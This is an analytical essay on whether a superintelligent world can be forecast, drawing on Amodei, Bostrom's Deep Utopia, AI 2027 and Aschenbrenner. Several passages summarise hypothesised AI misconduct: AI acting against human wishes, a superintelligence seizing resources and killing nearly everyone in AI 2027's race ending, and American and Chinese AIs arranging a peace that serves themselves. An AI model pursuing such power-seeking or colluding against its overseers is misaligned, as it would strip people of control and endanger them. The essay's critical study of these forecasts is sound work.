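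Amodei wrote *The Adolescence of Technology* about the dangers he had mostly left out in 2024. He kept his earlier definition of powerful AI and thought such AI could be one to two years away. He grouped the dangers into AI acting against human wishes, destructive misuse, seizure of power, economic disruption and the indirect effects of rapid change. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

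Amodei also came to give much more weight to AI that improves AI. In a 2024 footnote, he expected this to happen but to matter less than people might imagine, because other factors would limit the effect. By 2026 Claude was writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought AI might be one to two years from building its successor without human help. The two positions are compatible because AI research is mostly done on computers and so avoids many of the delays in biology, although a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

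Amodei also became more worried about work. In 2024 he had expected comparative advantage to keep people employed for a while: even if AI is better at everything, total output can be higher when people do the tasks where AI's lead is smallest. In 2026 he said he would bet "pretty strongly" against the job market adjusting as it had to earlier technologies. He argued that AI was improving too quickly and would also be good at most of the new jobs people might move into. If AI were thousands of times more productive than people, even small costs of dealing with them could outweigh the gains from trade.

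Amodei repeated his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That range allows for companies adopting AI slowly, which is one of the human constraints in his framework. He now expects slow adoption to delay the displacement only a little.

Amodei worries that even successful medicine could be dangerous. A century of biological progress in a few years might let people raise their own intelligence, but the changes could also make them unstable or hungry for power. He is fairly relaxed about whether people will find meaning. He enjoys video games and cycling up mountains without minding that others do them better, and he thinks people could live for projects they love if society stopped tying self-worth to economic value.

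### Deep Utopia: when there is always a shortcut

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks a harder version of this question by supposing that people have developed superintelligence safely and used it well. At technological maturity, the world is post-instrumental, so nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Human nature also becomes fully malleable, and people could change their bodies, abilities, moods and desires. According to the writer Calum Chace, Bostrom calls the power to modify one's own mental states "autopotency".

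In an interview with Spencer Greenberg, *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom said that *Deep Utopia* sets aside the problems of controlling AI, governing its use and treating digital minds well. This lets him ask what people would do if they had solved those problems.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom takes an activity and asks whether the best possible technology would offer a shortcut. Matthew Hammerton (2024) gives two of Bostrom's examples in a review of the same title. Tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept, so nobody would need to exercise, and AI could edit knowledge into their brains, so nobody would need to study. Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and the loss of practical reasons for almost everything else "deep redundancy".

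These shortcuts only need to be possible, however difficult they are. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom describes what downloading a skill would take. A machine would have to read perhaps trillions of connections between a person's brain cells and work out what they encode. It would then have to find and physically make changes that add the skill without damaging other knowledge or altering the personality too much. He thinks this is a task for mature superintelligence. Unlike a forecast, his argument doesn't depend on when anyone could do it.

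### What would still need a person

Some things would stay scarce even at technological maturity. Two billionaires cannot both own the world's biggest yacht, however rich the world becomes. Bostrom argues that some purposes would also survive, because only a particular person can fulfil them. Suppose a friend wants you, personally, to climb a mountain. No robot, however capable, could do that for you. He thinks traditions and relationships would provide many purposes of this kind. Even if a robot replaced a parent without anyone noticing, the child would lose the relationship with that parent.

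This is the strongest part of his argument, because it depends on what the friend or child wants rather than on any guess about technology. But it holds only if people keep wanting such things from one another.

Bostrom describes the rest of a good life in stages. People could have extreme pleasure, which he thinks critics dismiss too quickly, and could combine it with appreciating beauty or understanding truth. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to move a ball only with a club. Finally, he expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honoring ancestors or giving a life a beautiful shape. He compares these values to stars hidden by sunlight, because urgent needs now take up most of our attention and keep us from noticing them.

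According to Hammerton, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must produce value, which people could not do if their efforts were entirely redundant. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough for a meaningful life, and he develops a theory of meaning that allows this. He is optimistic overall, but told Greenberg that such a life would differ significantly from familiar human life and might require people to give up some of their values.

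### The reviewers' objections

Hammerton wants a firmer conclusion. Bostrom suggests that great experiences could make up for a loss of meaning, but does not say how to weigh one against the other. He also does not systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. A few months before the review, Bostrom told Greenberg that he designed the book to help readers think about these choices, without arguing for a single thesis. This explains why he gives no way to weigh experiences against meaning, but readers still need one to decide whether such a life would be better than their own.

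Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, doubts in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that the purposes Bostrom proposes for people in utopia would survive full knowledge. If scientists could calculate from your genes and training exactly how much you would lift, a weightlifting contest would have little suspense. If people became intelligent enough to work out which religion was true, worship might feel like paying taxes. He prefers zones without utopian technology, where a climber who falls can die, an idea Bostrom mentions only briefly. He also wishes Bostrom had written a story set in the utopia, because Alexander is not sure he could write one himself.

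The weightlifting example works because success in weightlifting depends on few things. Alexander accepts that team sports would be harder to predict, and people could choose games that involve more chance.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel questions whether the world would stay solved. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he argues that if even one kind of AI copies itself faster than its copies die, its numbers will grow exponentially. Resources cannot keep up, because even if civilization expands at almost the speed of light, the volume it can reach grows only with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually outpaces that. People would again have to compete for resources, which would give them something to strive for.

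That last step is doubtful, because the competitors would be superintelligences, so human effort might still make no difference. The rest of the argument is a serious problem for Bostrom. *Book review*, a post on GreaterWrong, also criticizes him for raising population pressure without explaining how to deal with it. A world government could perhaps limit copying, but that is part of the governance problem he sets aside.

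Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, objects that people in a solved world would not stay recognizably human. She argues that anyone who could change their body and mind at will would want to, so a solved world full of people with our biology and desires is a fantasy, and she asks which world Bostrom is writing about.

Bostrom agrees with much of this, since he also says that human nature would be malleable. He had defended such changes long before in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008), where he argued that some posthuman lives would be very good and that it could be very good *for us* to become posthuman. By "posthuman" he meant someone with at least one capacity, such as health, thinking or emotion, far beyond the present human range. He considered the objections that becoming posthuman might end a person's identity, break their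 commitments or destroy their way of life.

*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* develops the first of these doubts, arguing that people who hope to become posthuman need two incompatible views of the self. To believe they could survive having their minds copied into a computer, they must think a person is only a pattern, mental or physical. But if a person is only a pattern, the paper argues, personal survival is not what matters, and they lose their usual reason for wanting to become posthuman. The dilemma is less troubling for someone who wants good lives to exist, whoever lives them.

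The ability to edit desires raises a further difficulty for *Deep Utopia*, because people could make the problem of purpose disappear by removing their wish for it. A commenter on the GreaterWrong review made a similar point about sadness. The reviewer replied that Bostrom expects people to be able to engineer sadness away but, as far as the reviewer could recall, gives no clear advice on when they should. Arguments from limits can't provide that advice, because they show which changes people could make to themselves, not which ones would be good.

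## Whether a superintelligent world can be foreseen at all

The opacity objection turns Vinge's claim, that human models of the world stop working once greater-than-human intelligence exists, into a reason to ignore detailed scenarios. LessWrong gives the core of the argument in a few lines. With the remaining steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. Anyone who could predict every choice of a superintelligence would be as capable as it is.
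2. People are not that capable, so they cannot predict all its choices.
3. Its choices will largely shape the world.
4. Detailed accounts of that world are therefore guesses.

The objection's starting point is sound, or close to it, as Yudkowsky's example of Deep Blue shows. But it implies only that people will predict some of a superintelligence's choices wrongly. The conclusion that the world cannot be foreseen also requires assuming that the choices people cannot predict are the ones that determine what the world is like. People in London can predict that July will be warmer than January without being able to predict the path of a single air molecule.

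The argument also has little to do with machines. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1950s that nobody can predict the growth of human knowledge, because anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He was right about the content of discoveries, but people have forecast some things about technology quite well, such as the falling price of computing.

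### Who makes the objection

Few critics seem to have made this objection in print against any of the four works. The closest example is a comment under the forum post *My AI predictions for 2027*, where a reader suggests that the concrete details of *AI 2027* are likely to be wrong even if AI progresses very fast. This point concerns the conjunction problem at least as much as superhuman minds.

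Vitalik Buterin disputes the scenario's assumptions in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), objecting that the leading AI gains godlike economic and destructive powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes. Another critic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, calls the scenario "undeniably vivid" in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* and compares parts of it to a thriller. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, praises it as "a really impressive scenario/forecast".

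The objection is mostly older and more general. On a mailing list in July 1998, one member wrote that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson answered in *Re: The Singularity* that there is "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. When another message doubted that humans could sensibly speculate about posthumans, Hanson asked what would count as a "sensible" speculation. This is a good question because a forecast can be far from certain and still be much better than no forecast.

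Doubting that people can foresee a superintelligent world is different from doubting that superintelligence will come. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, deals only with whether it will come. He multiplies the probabilities that people build human-level AI within a hundred years, that such AI then rapidly improves itself, and that the result transforms the world. With moderate values for each, the product is between about 1% and 50%. One reader replied that he didn't think the singularity was "tosh", only predictions about what would happen after it. This reader would consider the later parts of *AI 2027* worthless even if AI succeeded, whereas someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming would think them wrong because AI will fall short.

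### Moves and outcomes

Yudkowsky's reply to the objection is that predicting an agent's moves is different from predicting the outcome. Chess ratings show how far apart the two can be. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. No moves appear in the formula, and someone who had never learned how a knight moves could use it. As the gap between the players widens, the weaker one finds it harder to guess the stronger one's moves, but the result becomes *more* certain.

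The formula works because everyone knows that a chess player wants to win. It would be badly wrong about a strong player who was trying to lose. A superintelligence's goals are much less clear. *AI 2027* acknowledges that researchers have reached no consensus on what goals early AGIs might have, and it adopts one hypothesis because the story needs one. Its two endings show how much depends on those goals. Both contain superintelligence by the spring of 2028, but in one it kills nearly everyone and in the other it does what its overseers want.

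Chess is also unusual because players have ratings from past games and start with equal pieces. There are no past games against a superintelligence from which to rate it. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a decent club player, so ability alone does not settle the result. Buterin's objection is essentially about starting resources, because he doubts that everyone else would be as poorly defended as the scenario assumes.

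We can predict some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more information and resources, just as almost any plan in chess goes better if you keep your queen. *AI 2027* predicts that training will teach AI to pursue such useful things, and then to pursue them for their own sake. If this is right, a superintelligence would probably try to gain resources, whatever else it wanted. But we could not predict from this whether it would leave enough for people, because that depends on the rest of its goals.

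### What the critics of 1998 thought they could predict

In 1998, Hanson organized an exchange about Vinge's idea. The participants largely discussed which kinds of human knowledge would still apply after superintelligence, and they proposed physics, economics, natural selection and the goals of whoever builds the AI.

Nielsen argued that physics can help people predict the future. He considered an event usefully predictable whenever people have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but he was clearly more likely to win. Physics can also rule some outcomes out. In 1982, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. So people can find new limits on future technology without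 knowing what the technology will be. Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could predict social and political institutions.

Vinge called the world after the singularity unknowable, but he recalled having made the bold suggestion that any goal humans could state and objectively measure might be attainable in it. He also accepted that some clear goals would be out of reach even for superhumans.

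Long before he wrote *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom complained that making unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity created a mental block. He argued that if nobody could know anything about the world afterward, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because no one could tell what effect any action would have. That consequence is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that the claim of unpredictability is false.

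His own predictions were more helpful. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of what they did. He also thought the world would probably settle into one of a fairly small number of states, each containing as much as possible of whatever the superintelligence's creators valued. Even then, people might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter contained the most pleasure, for example, or imagine what living there would be like.

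The weak point is inferring the AI's values from its creators' values. Bostrom thought the two would match unless someone made a serious mistake. The race ending of *AI 2027* depicts such a mistake, and its authors considered it the more plausible of the two endings. *Deep Utopia* avoids the problem by assuming that people have already solved it.

Yudkowsky, who also took part, held the opposite view at the time, arguing that hardly anything people use to make predictions would survive. He thought superintelligent design would override natural selection. Game theory, the mathematics of how agents with different aims deal with one another, needs more than one agent, conflicting goals and limited resources, and he saw no guarantee that any of these would remain. This is a good argument against relying on economics, since a world with one superintelligence in charge might have no competition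 to analyze. It is a weaker argument against relying on physics, because the computers he expected superintelligences to make from ordinary matter would still have to obey physical law.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list where the discussion continued, defended prediction. He granted, for the sake of argument, that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects. But insects can still predict us in the ways that matter to them. A butterfly that flies away from every large animal also escapes people who want to catch it, even though it doesn't know why they want to. People might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about minds far beyond their own.

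But butterflies got their instinct from a very long history of meeting large animals, and it doesn't help them against insecticide. People have no such history with superintelligence. Finney's example is good evidence that a much simpler mind can predict a greater one in some respects, but it doesn't show which ones.

### Concepts that nobody has yet

Hanson went further than Finney and rejected the comparison with animals. In his view a goldfish does not understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all, whereas humans have language and can discuss almost anything. He pointed out that people had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. He saw little reason to doubt that someone could explain to us whatever new concepts superhuman minds required.

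He may well be right, but people can understand an explanation without having been able to foresee what it explains. A club player can understand a grandmaster's winning move once someone has gone through it, but would not have found it alone. Similarly, people can't use a concept in a forecast before they have it, even if they could understand it once it was explained.

*AI 2027* illustrates the difficulty by comparison with the inventors of the steam engine, who could hardly have guessed the output of a modern car factory. When Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712, nobody could have considered a factory in which every machine had its own electric motor. A forecaster listing possible futures would have omitted it, rather than judged it unlikely, and so given too much probability to everything on the list. Any forecast of a superintelligent world probably has the same fault, which no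 amount of care with the listed possibilities will fix.

But some knowledge of steam engines lasted. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the greatest share of heat that any engine running between two given temperatures could turn into work. His limit still applies to modern power stations, even though he could not have pictured their machinery.

Amodei simplifies the problem by asking what human biologists would achieve in the next hundred years without AI, and then supposing that AI gets there sooner. People know something about how human biology advances, so this is easier than predicting directly what powerful AI would discover. The method assumes, though, that AI would find roughly what people would have found. If AI had much better ideas, his account would probably be too modest, especially about discoveries that no human would have made.

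### Why the authors wrote in detail anyway

Writers of these scenarios concede much of this. Amodei calls his essay a set of "guesses" and hopes that it gives the right general impression "even if most details end up being wrong". *AI 2027* calls its own project "an impossible task" and says that, by October 2027 in its story, forecasting is like guessing the moves of a far better chess player. It deliberately invents the AI's moves anyway, on the grounds that saying only that the AI would find some way to win would lose much of the project's value.

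Their defense is that details expose mistakes. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing any proposal by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. Someone who wants America to "win the race" to AGI, for instance, must then say what America would do with a one-year lead while China hurries to catch up. The group found such a mistake in its own next scenario, in which the United States and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder. The writers realized that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist, so they went back and added a crash program to develop it.

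The group compares this to military planning, where a general must say which troops will take which beach and how the enemy might respond. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* repeats the comparison and quotes Dwight Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless "but planning is everything".

This is a good defense, but it applies mostly to the years before superintelligence. The missing technology mattered because human governments would have to trust each other, and people know a fair amount about how governments behave. Officers playing a war game over Taiwan know the ships, the distances and something about the opponent. A scenario can test a plan for controlling a superintelligence in the same way only if its writers can imagine what the superintelligence would try. If they can't, a plan that works in the story might still fail in reality. Failure in the story is more informative, because a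 real superintelligence could presumably find any weakness the writers found.

### What imagining a future does to its probability

Imagining an event makes people think it more likely. In an experiment on the American election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group was then more inclined to expect the result it had imagined. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described a similar effect in experts. After they had worked through detailed scenarios of a country's future, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to more than 100%. The more open-minded experts were more susceptible, though they were generally better forecasters.

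AI Futures Project accepts that its method carries this risk. Writing out a story in detail can make the writers overestimate its likelihood, and they may become more confident while still confused about whatever they skipped. Probabilities are also awkward to include in a narrative, so readers cannot easily see which parts the writers believe most. The group thinks the biggest danger may be anchoring, or staying too close to a first estimate. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) finds anchoring more likely when planners rely on a single scenario.

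The usual remedy is to write several scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's GO-Science, combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five futures against which officials can test their policies. GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of each. Having several scenarios reduces the temptation to plan for only one, but Tetlock's results suggest that readers can assign a probability to each new scenario without lowering their estimates for the others. A reader might give three incompatible scenarios probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%. These add up to 150%, so the reader must cut the total by at least a third, and by more to leave room for futures that nobody has described.

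How much this matters depends on what the scenario is for. A scenario that reveals a flaw in a plan is useful whether or not it comes true. But *AI 2027* states that its goal is "predictive accuracy". Its vividness is a reason to trust it less as a forecast, in addition to any doubt the reader has about predicting superhuman minds.

### Sorting the claims

The opacity objection is much stronger against some claims than others, and each of the four works mixes several kinds.

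| Kind of claim | Examples | Force of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Nothing travels faster than light (Amodei); matter can copy itself within hours, as bacteria do (*AI 2027*) | Very weak |
| Broad trends | Computing power and better algorithms multiply AI's inputs tenfold a year (Aschenbrenner); AI fits a century of biology into five to ten years (Amodei) | None before superintelligence, and growing after it |
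| Outcomes given a goal | A country decades ahead in technology wins its wars (Aschenbrenner); an AI that wants to expand overcomes human resistance (*AI 2027*) | Moderate, and strong if the goal is unknown |
| Specific actions | American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace that serves themselves (*AI 2027*) | Very strong |
| Human values | A friend's wish that you climb a mountain gives you a purpose no robot can fulfil (Bostrom) | Weak for what is worth wanting, stronger for what people will want |

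Predictions based on physical laws are safe unless the physics is wrong, because a superintelligence cannot break those laws. But some apparent limits, such as the need to experiment on live animals, only reflect today's methods, and a superintelligence could find ways around many of them. Real limits can also make the future easier to predict. *AI 2027* considers a case in which human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years. AI that made progress a hundred times faster would run out after 18 to 37 days, so even an extremely fast intelligence explosion would soon level off.

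Extrapolating trends is riskier, because a trend continues only while its causes do. Alexander Chislenko, another participant in 1998, observed that people had tracked population growth until it slowed, then growth in energy use until that slowed too, and had then turned to space travel and later to computing power. Aschenbrenner's estimates of computing power mostly concern years in which human companies are still building the datacenters, so the objection hardly affects them. Amodei's predicted century of progress in biology starts only once powerful AI exists, so it is less secure.

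Aschenbrenner's claim about war is the best supported of the claims about outcomes, because people know that countries at war want to win and have seen what a large technological lead does. The claim that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity resembles the chess calculation, but both the size of its lead and its hostility are assumptions.

Vinge's claim most weakens predictions of specific actions, but only when the superintelligence is the one acting. It has almost nothing to do with the committee vote in October 2027, which is a decision by ten people and is doubtful because of the conjunction problem. The killing of nearly everyone in 2030 combines two kinds of claim. The first is that an AI with such goals would eventually remove people who stood in its way, which is a prediction about an outcome and fairly reasonable if the goals are right. The second is the year and the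 method, which are specific choices by the superintelligence, so Vinge's claim applies to them.

Bostrom's claims about value are the hardest to classify. People can argue now about whether a life of friendship and appreciation would be good, without predicting what any superintelligence does. But they would need a forecast to say whether anyone will still want such a life. At technological maturity people could edit their own desires, probably with the advice of minds much more persuasive than ours, so predicting what people will want may be no easier than predicting what the superintelligence does.
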